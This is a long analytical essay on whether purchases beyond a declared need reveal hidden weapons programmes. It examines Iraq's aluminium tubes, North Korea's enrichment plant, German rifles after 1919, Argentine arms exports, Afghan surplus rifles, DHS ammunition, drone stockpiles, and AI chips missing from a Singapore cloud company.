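CIA analysts saw the tubes as the first physical proof that Iraq had revived its centrifuge programme. Some thought the number of tubes showed that Iraq was well on the way to building thousands or even tens of thousands of centrifuges. Most American intelligence agencies adopted the CIA's view in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (October 2002). They called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes, along with its attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its enrichment programme.

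The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented in the same document because it thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. It accepted the Energy Department's view that they were poorly suited to centrifuges and added its own reasons, beginning with "the very large quantities being sought". It also cited the way Iraq had tested the tubes and Iraq's unusual carelessness about secrecy. The Energy Department, the US government's main source of nuclear expertise, had already made the point about quantity in an intelligence note of 13 September. Its experts wrote in *Iraq* (2002) that neither the specifications nor the number of tubes matched what they would expect for centrifuges.

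The majority and the dissenters drew opposite conclusions from the same number, though they largely agreed on the arithmetic. A centrifuge made from these tubes would have performed poorly. Iraq had built a prototype before 1991, with German help, that could do four to five times as much work. All the agencies agreed that Iraq would need about 25,000 of the poorer machines to make enough uranium for roughly two weapons a year.

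The fullest version of the calculation is in *Case Study* (2005), the chapter on Iraq by the WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed to find out why the intelligence was wrong. For one weapon a year, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines. The tubes it wanted would have made 100,000 to 150,000, enough for eight to ten weapons a year. (The upper figure exceeds the number of tubes, presumably because Iraq could have cut one tube into more than one part.)

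The CIA thought the poor design explained the large order, since a state that can build only bad centrifuges needs a great many. The Energy Department thought the design made it implausible that the tubes were for centrifuges, because no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many machines and Iraq already knew of a better design.

The CIA's argument had some merit, because the old aluminium designs were the only ones Iraq had built without extensive foreign help, and an isolated country might settle for what it can make. That would explain an order of tubes for perhaps 25,000 machines, but not why a government that needed to move quickly and secretly would plan a plant at least four times that size.

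If the tubes were for centrifuges, an order that large implied orders for other parts. Albright points out that 25,000 centrifuges would need 25,000 outer casings, 50,000 end caps and tens of thousands of bearings, many made of materials Iraq could not legally import. Western agencies detected no such purchases. They should have found some if Iraq was buying these parts as carelessly as the tubes, whose specifications its agents faxed abroad and whose tenders sometimes appeared on aluminium-industry websites. The CIA partly attributed the lack of information to Iraq's skill at concealment.

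### How many tubes the rockets needed

An analyst had to know how many tubes Iraq would want for rockets to choose between the two readings. Much of that information was already on file. Iraq had bought more than 100,000 Italian air-to-ground rockets in 1985 and then set out to copy them as an 81-millimetre ground-launched rocket. For this it imported 160,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions as those it tried to buy in 2001. UN inspectors saw thousands of them in the 1990s. According to the Energy Department's note, the IAEA found 66,437 in 1996.

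Iraq had stored the tubes outdoors without a protective coating, and most of them corroded. When it restarted the rocket programme in about 2000, it could salvage fewer than 20,000. Its factory made roughly 10,000 rockets a year, each with one tube, and by the end of 2002 about 7,000 good tubes were left, less than a year's supply. The rocket programme therefore needed new tubes. It did not need 114,000 of them soon:

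> 114,000 tubes ÷ 10,000 rockets a year ≈ 11 years' production.

The order was about 11 times one year's use. If the tubes were for centrifuges, it was roughly ten times what one weapon a year required. Because the order exceeded both needs by about the same factor, the excess alone could not show which purpose was the real one.

Iraq's earlier purchases are a better guide. It had once bought 160,000 of these tubes for rockets, which was sixteen years' supply at the later rate of production, while no state had ever built anything like 100,000 centrifuges. An order this large was therefore more likely if the tubes were for rockets than if they were for centrifuges (a likelihood ratio below 1), and INR was right to count the quantity as evidence against a nuclear use. Iraq also asked for a corrosion-resistant coating, which made sense for a buyer that planned to store tubes for years and had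 already lost one stock to the weather.

The production rate became clear only after inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but the CIA could have known about the earlier stock of tubes before then. Iraq had declared it to the IAEA, and the Energy Department had published a detailed comparison with the rocket's tubes in August 2001.

### Errors in the calculations

Some of the analysis also contained simple factual errors, which the Senate Intelligence Committee found and Levi (2004) reviewed in *Technical Difficulties*. In June 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes' dimensions matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, but they matched none of the designs by that centrifuge's inventor. In August the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, reported that the old centrifuge's walls were almost three times as thick as they really were, which made them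 look similar to the walls of Iraq's tubes. The October 2002 estimate included the wrong figure.

The estimate also compared the tubes with two different centrifuge designs. The diameter of Iraq's tubes was close to that of the 1950s centrifuge, but their length and thickness were not, so analysts compared those with a 1940s machine that no state had ever used on a significant scale. Many tubes can appear to be centrifuge parts if analysts may choose a new design for each measurement.

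The comparison with rockets made the opposite error and understated the match. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, compared the tubes with two American rockets, found large differences, and judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. It did not compare them with Iraq's own rocket, whose tubes were identical. Its two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which Iraq's was based, but the CIA refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

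Iraq was paying "up to" $17.50 per tube, less than the $19.27 that an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department for tubes without the tight manufacturing tolerances Iraq wanted. The estimate nevertheless treated Iraq's price as high and therefore as a sign of the purchase's importance.

Those tolerances became the CIA's main argument in late 2002, because the agency saw no reason to demand such precision for a rocket that would explode. The Energy Department replied that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign product often specify more precision than they need. The Iraqi responsible for the tolerances told IAEA inspectors that he wanted the rockets to fly straighter and not jam in the launcher, after one jammed and blew up in a test. The timing also weakened the argument, since the CIA had decided that the first shipment was for centrifuges when its tolerances were looser.

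### What the inquiries concluded

The Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that the information available to the agencies had pointed to a conventional rocket programme, not a nuclear one (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The WMD Commission agreed that an even-handed assessment would have favoured rockets. It accepted that analysts often have to guess, but said that this question was largely technical and that the important facts were "known or knowable".

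The Commission blamed a presumption more than a lack of data. After the 1991 war, the agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than they had thought, and they were determined not to underestimate it again. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story and counted it as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. If they would have taken either a confession or a denial as support for the nuclear theory, they should have given Iraq's answer no weight.

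The agencies' majority was also weaker evidence than it sounded. Roughly ten agencies had one vote each on the estimate, and those with no centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those with some. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. According to Albright, most of the agencies thought so, but virtually all the centrifuge specialists who had looked at the case did not.

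The Commission also criticised the Energy Department, which rejected the nuclear explanation for the tubes but still joined the majority in finding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on other evidence the Commission considered very thin. One of the department's analysts told the Commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

The Iraq Survey Group found no sign of a centrifuge project that used the tubes and judged that rockets were the best explanation. Some details did not fit that explanation well. Earlier Iraqi rockets had used less precise tubes, and just before the war the factory was accepting inferior tubes made in Iraq while purchasers still looked for better ones abroad. The Survey Group attributed most of this to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. That is a little convenient, but the nuclear theory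 has far larger gaps. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme before 1991 and had hidden its documents from inspectors for twelve years, told Albright that he would never have chosen a centrifuge design that used these tubes, because it would have needed too many machines.

### North Korea's tubes

The evidence against North Korea was better from the start. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad, had supplied it with blueprints and about two dozen centrifuges. The tubes North Korea bought were also made of a different alloy from Iraq's, and they matched the outer casing of a centrifuge that Khan's network sold.

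Zhang (2009), in *Assessing North Korea's uranium enrichment capabilities*, lists 150 tons of tubes from a Russian trader and estimates that they would have been enough for about 2,600 centrifuges of an early Pakistani type, the P1. Zhang also lists a shipment of 22 tons, presumably part of a larger order, that the authorities blocked in April 2003. AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005), relaying a Japanese newspaper, reports that North Korea sought 200 tons from Germany until officials stopped the deal that same month. At Zhang's rate, the blocked shipment would have been enough for about 380 centrifuges, and the whole German order for about 3,500.

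American agencies had suspected for years that North Korea was working on enrichment. According to Arms Control Wonk (2014), a specialist blog, the tubes changed their view of the scale of that work. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge plant. Once complete, the plant could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Other officials told reporters that it might be ready by the end of 2003 and produce enough for six.

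By 2007 no such plant had been found. That February, Albright (2007) argued in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* that it probably did not exist and perhaps never had. He did not doubt that North Korea had a small programme, but he disputed the CIA's leap from a few dozen centrifuges to several thousand, which he thought was based mainly on the tubes.

He offered three other explanations for the purchases. North Korea might have bought everything it could for a plant it was unable to build, and stored the tubes in a warehouse. It might have bought them for another country, as one European intelligence service believed at the time. Or it might have started building a large plant and given up. Here too, orders for other sensitive parts seemed to be missing, although North Korea's limited industry should have needed to import many of them.

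The agencies became more cautious. In August 2007 they had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire an enrichment capability and at least moderate confidence that it was still trying, but said they did not know how far it had got. North Korea later let American experts see the Russian tubes. Zhang reports that it had not used them in centrifuges as of 2008, although American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on a sample and have argued about where the traces came from.

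### The plant at Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and two colleagues into a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Hecker had expected a few small groups of centrifuges but saw two long halls full of them, as he describes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010). The chief engineer said there were 2,000, that work had begun in April 2009, and that the plant was already making low-enriched uranium for a reactor. Hecker could not confirm that it was running.

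Hecker wrote that the North Korean enrichment plant went well beyond his estimates and those of most other analysts. In December, Hecker (2010) added that he was not surprised to find a programme but was stunned by its size and sophistication. Zhang had predicted "a very limited capacity for enrichment" in June 2009, two months after construction began, according to North Korea.

The CIA was therefore right that North Korea wanted enrichment, which its critics had never denied. *NORK Enrichment Facility* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), by the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, argues that nobody questioned whether North Korea was seeking enrichment in 2002, and that the dispute was only over how much it was doing.

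The 2002 estimate looks wrong about the date. The building Hecker saw could not have been the plant the CIA had in mind, because he had been inside it in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel. Lewis reports that American officials knew there was no enrichment plant there in April 2009. The CIA could still be right if there was an earlier plant somewhere else. Hecker thought a second site possible, and 2,000 centrifuges in nineteen months is fast for a country with no practice. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, observed that if the North Koreans had told the truth, they had done better than Iran in less time. But the possibility of a second plant is weak support for an estimate that gave a completion date.

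The 2002 estimate may also have helped bring about the plant discovered in 2010. The United States reacted to the alleged plant as though it already existed or soon would, and the 1994 agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium production collapsed. Lewis argues that this set off the events that led North Korea to build the plant at Yongbyon. North Korea was already buying the technology and might have built the plant anyway. Because either explanation is possible, the discovery does not settle whether the original inference was sound.

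The size of North Korea's enrichment programme remained uncertain long after its existence was clear. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimated that at the end of 2014 North Korea had 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium if it had one large plant, and 240 kilograms if it had two. North Korean state media have since published photographs of centrifuge halls. *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, from the same institute, finds the machines consistent with the P2, a more advanced design from Khan's network, and names two sites, Yongbyon and Kangsong. As of 2026, the case that North Korea enriches uranium no longer depends on the aluminium tubes, but the photographs cannot establish when the first large plant began operating or whether anyone was building one in 2002.

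### A surplus needs a measured alternative

Iraq's purchases of growth media and aluminium tubes could both be compared with the amounts their innocent-sounding explanations required. Hospitals could never have used so much media, but a rocket factory with a history of buying in bulk could plausibly have wanted 114,000 tubes. The comparison correctly counted against the hospital explanation and supported the rocket explanation.

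Nobody published a comparable figure for North Korea. Albright notes that tubes of this kind are easy to buy internationally and are not by themselves a reliable sign of a centrifuge plant. If North Korea's ordinary factories used 100 tons of such tubing a year, the Russian purchase was eighteen months' supply. If they used one ton, it was 150 years' supply and very hard to explain innocently. Without knowing how much the factories used, an analyst could say how many centrifuges the tubes would make but not whether the purchase was excessive. Khan's sales and the tubes' match with a centrifuge part were stronger evidence of a programme, and neither depended on the tonnage.

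Estimating centrifuges from a count of tubes gives at best an upper limit on one part of a plant, and is a poor guide to what the plant can produce. Zhang expected 2,600 of the older machines to make about 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Hecker calculated that the 2,000 newer ones at Yongbyon could make up to 40 kilograms a year if North Korea rearranged them for the purpose. An analyst who counted every tube correctly but assumed the older model would have overestimated the number of machines and underestimated the uranium.

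In Iraq, the lack of other centrifuge parts rightly counted as evidence against a centrifuge plant, but the same check was less reliable in North Korea. North Korea must have obtained parts for 2,000 centrifuges, yet in January 2007 a senior American official saw no recent evidence of purchases for a large programme, and Zhang could still find none in 2009. North Korea may have bought the parts later, bought them unnoticed, or made them itself, as the chief engineer told Hecker. Heinonen (2020) thinks North Korea's nuclear programme probably relies increasingly on domestic industry. As it does, foreign suppliers and customs officers will see fewer orders, and a lack of suspicious purchases will be weaker evidence that the programme is not growing.

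## Do weapons in excess of their declared users reveal a hidden force?

The need for rifles is easier to estimate than the need for aluminium tubes, because a soldier can fire only one rifle at a time and most governments give at least a rough size for their armies. If a government declares 100,000 soldiers but has 300,000 rifles, it may have undeclared soldiers, be passing rifles to somebody else, or be keeping many of them in storage.

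Even an honest army rarely has exactly one rifle per soldier. Suppose a state has 100,000 regular soldiers and 50,000 reservists whom it would have to arm at short notice. Its training schools keep 5,000 rifles for recruits, and it holds one spare for every ten people to replace weapons that are lost or under repair. It needs

> 150,000 + 5,000 + 15,000 = 170,000 rifles.

An analyst who knew only the size of the regular army would calculate an excess ratio of 1.7, even though the state has no surplus weapons. Most of the difference comes from reservists. This is a problem for the test because reservists spend most of the year in civilian jobs, so an outsider can't easily count them.

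### Germany's rifles after 1919

The victors of the First World War set Germany's need for weapons in the peace treaty, which limited its army to 100,000 men, 84,000 rifles and 18,000 carbines, according to *Table No. 3.—Maximum stocks authorised* in the Office of the Historian's US State Department edition of the treaty. That is 1.02 weapons per man. Germany could keep another 4 percent as replacements, for a limit of 106,080. The Allies presumably kept the ratio so low to prevent Germany from arming reserves. They later raised the limit to 156,080 and nearly doubled the permitted ammunition for rifles and machine guns. A stock of 150,000 rifles would have seriously breached the first limit but been legal under the second, even though the army was the same size.

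By either limit, Germany started with a huge surplus. The Office of the Historian's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material* records Adolf Hitler's statement in March 1935 that Germany had handed over about 6 million rifles and carbines. He had a motive to exaggerate how thoroughly Germany had disarmed, but the New York Times reported in 1922 that Germany had destroyed 5.9 million. Six million is 59 times the original limit, a higher ratio than the 39 that discredited Iraq's hospital story. But everyone knew that Germany had just disbanded an army of millions, so the surplus was no sign of a hidden force.

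The Allies' control commission had to find any war material Germany had not handed over. It had about 400 officers and made 33,381 inspection visits before it left in 1927, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992). It could not draw up a material balance because it never knew how much Germany had at the start. The German army had demobilised and disposed of many weapons before inspectors arrived, and the two sides argued for years about how many it had already destroyed. The treaty also did not define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted.

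The commission relied heavily on informers instead. It paid them up to 2.5 percent of the value of whatever they helped it find, capped at 10,000 marks. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, or roughly one for every three Germans, which is hard to believe.

Inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns in one plant in Saxony, although the treaty allowed the whole army only 84 howitzers of that calibre. A factory at Wittenau had 113,000 rough castings for rifle barrels and 17,000 for machine-gun barrels, according to *Germany’s Rifle Stores*, a 1925 press report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive. The rifle castings were enough to re-equip the army about once. The machine-gun castings are harder to explain as spares, because the army was allowed only 1,926 machine guns, or 2,336 under the later limit.

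These stocks broke the treaty, but they are weaker evidence of a hidden army. A factory that had made machine guns until 1918 could easily have had unfinished barrels left over, and its owners had commercial reasons not to scrap them. The commission learned more about undeclared soldiers by looking for the men. It reported that young volunteers were illegally joining the army for about two months at a time to train. *Disarmament*, a June 1925 cable report in Papers Past, describes an Allied demand that Germany cut its police from 180,000 to 150,000 and remove their military character. Germany also had armed civilian guards and paramilitary groups, which local officials often supported.

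All this did amount to a modest hidden force. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated its importance, because even if Germany had mobilised everyone it had illegally trained, it would have had fewer men than France's active army alone, and no heavy weapons. He considers the secret development of new weapons more serious. Germany was working on tanks, poison gas and military aircraft in the Soviet Union, including at a tank school in Kazan. The commission could not inspect there, and counting rifles in Saxony would not have revealed this work.

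A general inspection in the mid-1920s, with more than 2,000 site visits in five months, found that Germany had complied with the disarmament terms in 95 percent of cases. That percentage counts a missing crate of rifles the same as an illegal general staff. The Allies' remaining complaints were mostly about the general staff, the police, the training of irregular forces and the conversion of factories.

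The Allies withdrew the commission anyway, because relations with Germany had improved. They sent its final report to the League of Nations in July 1927, and the League kept it in its archives, as the British minister Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1933). A Belgian senator had parts of it published that November. They described hidden arms, militarised police and young people training with the army (*Germany's Obligations*, Papers Past). By then, Germany was rearming more or less openly.

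### Artillery for a country without an army

Comparing the number of weapons with the number of declared users is easiest when the stated user has no soldiers. Between 1991 and 1995, President Carlos Menem of Argentina signed three decrees authorising arms exports to Panama and Venezuela. Panama had dissolved its army after the American invasion of 1989 and had only police and border forces. The weapons went to Croatia, then under a UN arms embargo, and to Ecuador, which was fighting a border war with Peru.

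The shipments consisted of rifles, artillery, mortars, anti-tank rockets and ammunition, according to the Taipei Times (2011). Seven shipments went to Croatia by sea, and three flights carried weapons to Ecuador in February 1995. CounterVortex's *Argentina* puts the total at 6,500 tons. That figure can't be used to estimate the number of soldiers, because a ton could be about 250 rifles or a few dozen artillery shells. But the types of weapon were enough to expose the problem, because Panama's police might have needed rifles but had no use for artillery.

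Panama's declared need for artillery was zero, so the excess ratio has no finite value. An official could have discovered this without inspectors or intelligence by looking up Panama's armed forces in a reference book. The false paperwork was less obvious where it named Venezuela, whose army might plausibly have bought Argentine weapons. A competent smuggler who knows about the headcount test will name a country with many soldiers.

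The surplus weapons were diverted to the known forces of two states at war, and neither Panama nor Venezuela was raising a secret army. The Christian Science Monitor's *Small wars, small arms, big graft* reports that a middleman in Bolivia falsified end-use certificates and went to prison, and that about $200 million from the transactions remained unaccounted for.

The courts took much longer to decide who was responsible. Menem admitted signing the decrees but said he did not know the weapons would go to Croatia and Ecuador, according to VOA's *Argentina’s Menem Cleared of Arms Smuggling* (2011). A court acquitted him in 2011, but an appeal court found him guilty in 2013, and he received a seven-year sentence. Argentina's highest criminal court then overturned the conviction, according to MercoPress' *Ex Argentine president Menem acquitted of arms shipments to Croatia and Ecuador* (2018).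 The fact that artillery was addressed to Panama was close to proof that the stated destination was false, but it did not establish whether the president knew.

### Rifles beyond the Afghan army's requirement

In Afghanistan, the United States supplied the weapons and helped decide how many the Afghan forces needed. The agreed requirement was in the Tashkil, the Afghan government's official list of its forces' personnel and equipment. In *Afghan National Security Forces* (July 2014), the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, SIGAR, compared this list with deliveries. It found that by November 2013 the army and police had received more than 112,000 weapons beyond the current requirement, about a quarter of the 465,000 small arms the Pentagon had supplied.

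The army's surplus of AK-47s alone was 83,184, and most of it resulted from a change of policy. Until 2010, the Pentagon had supplied both AK-47s and Western rifles such as the M16. It then agreed with the Afghan defence ministry that the army should use only NATO-standard weapons, but nobody arranged to take back the AK-47s. The purchases were reasonable when the Pentagon made them, and the rifles became surplus only when the list of declared needs changed after they had arrived.

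SIGAR also found that the Afghans preferred new weapons to repairing old ones. This raised the measured surplus because the auditors compared the requirement with everything delivered over the years, including rifles that no longer worked. The army had identified 20,606 AK-47s as beyond repair, and without them its surplus would have been about 62,600. The Americans also planned to move 11,029 AK-47s to the police, who were short of them, and this would have reduced the surplus to about 51,500. An army that replaced every worn-out rifle for twenty years could have an excess ratio of 2 on this measure and still have only one working rifle per soldier.

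The records were too poor to show where the surplus was. Of the 474,823 serial numbers in the American database in Kabul, 43 percent had missing or duplicated information. Some duplicates were clerical errors that could inflate the number of weapons delivered, but two different weapons did share the serial number 178203. At the Afghan army's central depot, the stock book gave the wrong total for 8 of the 11 types of weapon that SIGAR checked. Officials said the differences were weapons that had just arrived or gone out to units, but could not produce the transfer papers. At one police headquarters, an officer admitted that his staff had written the inventory three days after hearing that inspectors were coming.

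SIGAR attributed the excess to changed requirements and poor records, and did not allege that anyone was building a secret army. It worried that insurgents might obtain the extra weapons, but it had not traced the 112,000 to them. The audit cannot rule out large-scale diversion, because poor records could have hidden it.

The surplus was also likely to grow even if the number of weapons stayed the same. The requirement assumed 352,000 soldiers and police, but the Afghan government and its allies had a preliminary plan to reduce the force to 228,500 by 2017. If the need for rifles fell in proportion, a stock that exactly matched the old requirement would have had an excess ratio of 1.5. American officials were still supplying weapons for the larger force because the reduction was not yet official.

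The Pentagon replied that it was up to the Afghan government to decide whether it had too many weapons. This was a weak answer, as SIGAR pointed out, because the two governments had agreed on the requirement together.

### Eighty-four million rounds

Ammunition needs a different calculation because people use it up. In early 2013, large orders by the US Department of Homeland Security set off months of public speculation. The department includes the Border Patrol and the Secret Service, but some people suspected that it was preparing for civil unrest. Others thought it wanted to keep ammunition from civilians by buying up the supply. Officials at first ignored the rumours, but later said that the department bought only about 1 percent of the ammunition made in the United States each year (The Washington Times, 2013).

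*Department of Homeland Security Ammunition Purchases Have Declined since 2009* (2014), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, found that the department bought 84 million rounds in the 2013 fiscal year, fewer than in any of the previous five. Over six years, it bought an average of 1,200 rounds a year for each of its more than 70,000 armed staff.

Nearly all the ammunition the department bought was for training. Most of its armed staff had to pass a shooting test four times a year, some with several guns. A new Border Patrol agent used about 3,300 rounds in training, compared with about 600 a year for an experienced one, so purchases rose when the agency was hiring in 2008 and 2009. The department's officers fired only 331 rounds on duty in 2013, about one for every 250,000 it bought. Counting only the ammunition used in confrontations as the declared need would therefore make the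 excess ratio misleadingly high.

GAO used the number of staff, the guns they had to qualify with and the rounds allotted to each test to estimate how much ammunition the department's agencies should need. It concluded that their purchases were reasonable. GAO's estimate is stronger evidence than the department's own usage figures, which agencies had estimated partly from earlier purchases.

The auditors also compared the Department of Homeland Security with parts of the Justice Department, including the FBI. Between 2011 and 2013, Homeland Security bought about 1,000 rounds a year per armed officer, and the Justice agencies bought about 1,300. The comparison is useful mainly because the training requirements support it.

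In October 2013 the department had about 159 million rounds, enough for 22 months. GAO found that deliveries could take between 3 and 18 months, so a reserve of a year or more is sensible. Two Justice Department agencies had 13 to 20 months' supply.

The department's 29 open contracts, with a combined limit of about 704 million rounds, were easier to misread. Treating that limit as an order would give 10,000 rounds per officer, but it was the most the department could buy over several years. The department had to buy only about a month's supply, and paid for more only if it ordered more. An analyst should count deliveries and firm orders, but not options to buy.

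GAO's figures can also produce an apparent loss. The department reported 193 million rounds in stock in November 2012. Over roughly the following year it bought 84 million and estimated that it used 89 million, so about 188 million should have been left:

> 193 + 84 − 89 − 159 = 29 million rounds unaccounted for.

This is only a rough balance, because the dates do not quite match the fiscal year and the figure for use is an estimate. The Border Patrol's parent agency and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had also changed how they reported their stocks. The TSA's opening figure included about 11 million rounds ordered but not received. Officials said the new reporting rules could explain the changes. Without this context, someone with the same four numbers could have concluded that 29 million rounds were missing.

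The department had no hidden force. People saw a surplus because they ignored the ammunition used in training and misunderstood the contracts. The department could have prevented much of the speculation by publishing how many rounds each officer needed.

### What exporters are asked to check

An exporter has to make this judgement before the weapons leave, usually with less information than an auditor has. The main international guidance comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use items. In 1998 its members agreed a list of questions, since revised, for identifying "destabilising accumulations" of conventional weapons. One question is whether a state is acquiring weapons in quantities inconsistent with its likely requirements, which might suggest that it means to pass them on. Others are about its motives,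 the regional balance of forces and its ability to operate the weapons. Under separate guidelines for small arms, exporters should consider the recipient's legitimate security and defence needs.

Officials could have used these questions to stop the artillery for Panama, had they wanted to, but the Arrangement began work in 1996, too late for those shipments. The questions are less helpful with an order for 50,000 rifles from a country that has 40,000 soldiers and says it is replacing old stock. The guidance does not set a number of rifles per soldier or an allowance for reserves, and each government decides for itself. A fixed allowance would be easier to apply, but the Versailles limits show how arbitrary it can be.

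Exporters can look for earlier purchases in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991. Governments report how many major weapons they exported and imported the previous year, in categories such as tanks, large artillery, combat aircraft and warships. Because both the seller and the buyer are supposed to report each transfer, an analyst can compare their reports, as nuclear inspectors compare the records of shippers and receivers.

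The Register is much less useful for the headcount test. Reporting is voluntary, and far fewer governments take part than in the early 2000s. Reports on small arms, for which a headcount works best, are an optional addition. The Register also mainly covers transfers between countries, but the test requires a state's total stock, including weapons it made itself. Governments may report their holdings and domestic purchases, but many do not. A state with an empty record may have bought nothing, or may have bought many weapons without reporting them.

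A real surplus of weapons can look normal when reports are missing or personnel rolls are inflated. Corrupt commanders have a reason to invent soldiers, whose pay they can collect. If a tenth of the 352,000 posts in the Afghan forces had existed only on paper, then at one rifle per post, 35,200 rifles would have had no user. A comparison with the official strength would still have found no surplus.

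American auditors knew about this problem. The title of a 2011 SIGAR audit said the Afghan interior ministry still needed to do more "to Completely Verify ANP [Afghan National Police] Payroll Costs and Workforce Strength". Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister before the Taliban took over in 2021, later told the BBC that most of the 300,000 soldiers and police on the government's books had not existed. If he was even roughly right, the official requirement for weapons was much too high, and SIGAR's count of 112,000 excess weapons was therefore far too low.

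A government can also hide a surplus deliberately, by declaring a reserve force that never meets. An exporter should therefore also look for evidence that the declared troops exist, such as barracks, food contracts and training ranges. GAO could rely on its headcount because the American agencies had payrolls and shooting tests for their officers, but few exporters will get that kind of access to a foreign army.

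### When one operator uses a thousand weapons

An army's headcount indicates how many rifles it needs, because a soldier keeps one for years, but not how many first-person-view drones. A pilot steers these small attack drones through an onboard camera and usually destroys them by flying them into the target. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year, or roughly 12,300 a day. About 1,200 crews could use them all if each launched ten a day, or about 4,100 crews if each launched three. Either rate uses more than 1,000 drones per crew a year, so an analyst who allowed one drone per pilot would see a huge surplus in an army that was using nearly every drone it could get.

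It makes more sense to count these drones as ammunition:

> crews × launches per crew per day × days of fighting = drones needed.

The number of drones an army needs depends on conditions at the front as well as on how many pilots it has. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. At the lower failure rate, an army would need to launch 2.5 drones for each one that arrives, and at the higher rate it would need to launch 5. Better enemy jamming could therefore double the number of drones an army needs even if its number of pilots stays the same.

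An analyst can check the purchases of a country at war against reported launches, wreckage and videos of strikes. A country at peace uses drones only for training and buys the rest for a war that may never happen. In November 2025, US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Reuters that the army aimed to buy at least a million drones in the next two to three years. It had been buying about 50,000 a year. A test based on past purchases would give an excess ratio of about 7 to 10, although the army had announced the plan and was not hiding a force.

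At Ukraine's planned rate for 2025, a million drones would last 81 days. A government preparing for a 30-day war of that intensity would need about 370,000, so a million would be 2.7 times its need. If it prepared for 180 days, it would need 2.2 million, and a million would be less than half of that. An exporter can't verify how long a war the buyer is preparing for, but it can ask the buyer to state its planning assumptions before ordering, then compare them with the number of crews in training and the available storage space. If the buyer later assumes a longer war to justify its purchases, the exporter has reason to ask more questions.

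The number of pilots limits how many drones a force can use only while each drone needs its own pilot. If one person can launch fifty aircraft that find their own targets, a small unit can use as many weapons as a much larger force, and a state can build a large attack force without recruiting anyone. Having more drones than pilots would then indicate how automated the weapons were, and would no longer suggest hidden pilots.

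The weapons would still need explosives, launch equipment and storage. Warheads are probably the best thing to count, because every one-way attack drone needs one, while a large order of motors, cameras and batteries could be for farm or delivery drones. If a company says it is buying parts for 100,000 crop-monitoring aircraft but also orders 100,000 small explosive charges, an exporter has reason to suspect it is building weapons, even without knowing how many pilots it employs.

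## What does it show when a company buys more AI chips than inspectors can find?

A cloud company buys AI chips to rent out their computing power, and it needs as many as its customers will pay for. Outsiders often don't know the declared need, because they can't look up a cloud company's orders the way they can look up the size of an army. Suspicion of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, grew out of the question of where its chips were, which doesn't require an estimate of how many it needed.

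The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to limit China's use of them for defence and other strategic purposes, as CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore* explains. It restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022 and some weaker versions a year later. The Trump administration has since allowed some sales of the older H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, but it still bars sales of the next generation, Blackwell, to China. Until November 2026 the rules were much stricter about shipping chips to China than about renting them to Chinese companies. A company in Singapore or Malaysia could buy restricted chips, install them outside China and rent them to a Chinese customer. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia sees such rentals as a way to preserve America's lead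 in AI, while some US officials and politicians see them as a loophole.

### The missing Blackwells

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and soon became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia's staff had seen on visits to its data centres. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the findings, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing about 136,000 chips. More than half were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand of those on their visits.

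Those few thousand have to be compared with the Blackwells alone, since the visitors may have seen any number of older chips. More than half of 136,000 is at least 68,000. If Nvidia's staff saw 5,000, then

> 68,000 − 5,000 = 63,000 Blackwells were not in the halls they visited.

Completing this material balance requires subtracting the chips in storage, but nobody has published that number. An Nvidia official said the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centres. Nvidia also said it had located "substantially" all of the chips. If that means 95 percent of 136,000, then 6,800 are still missing, perhaps more than the number of Blackwells its staff saw installed.

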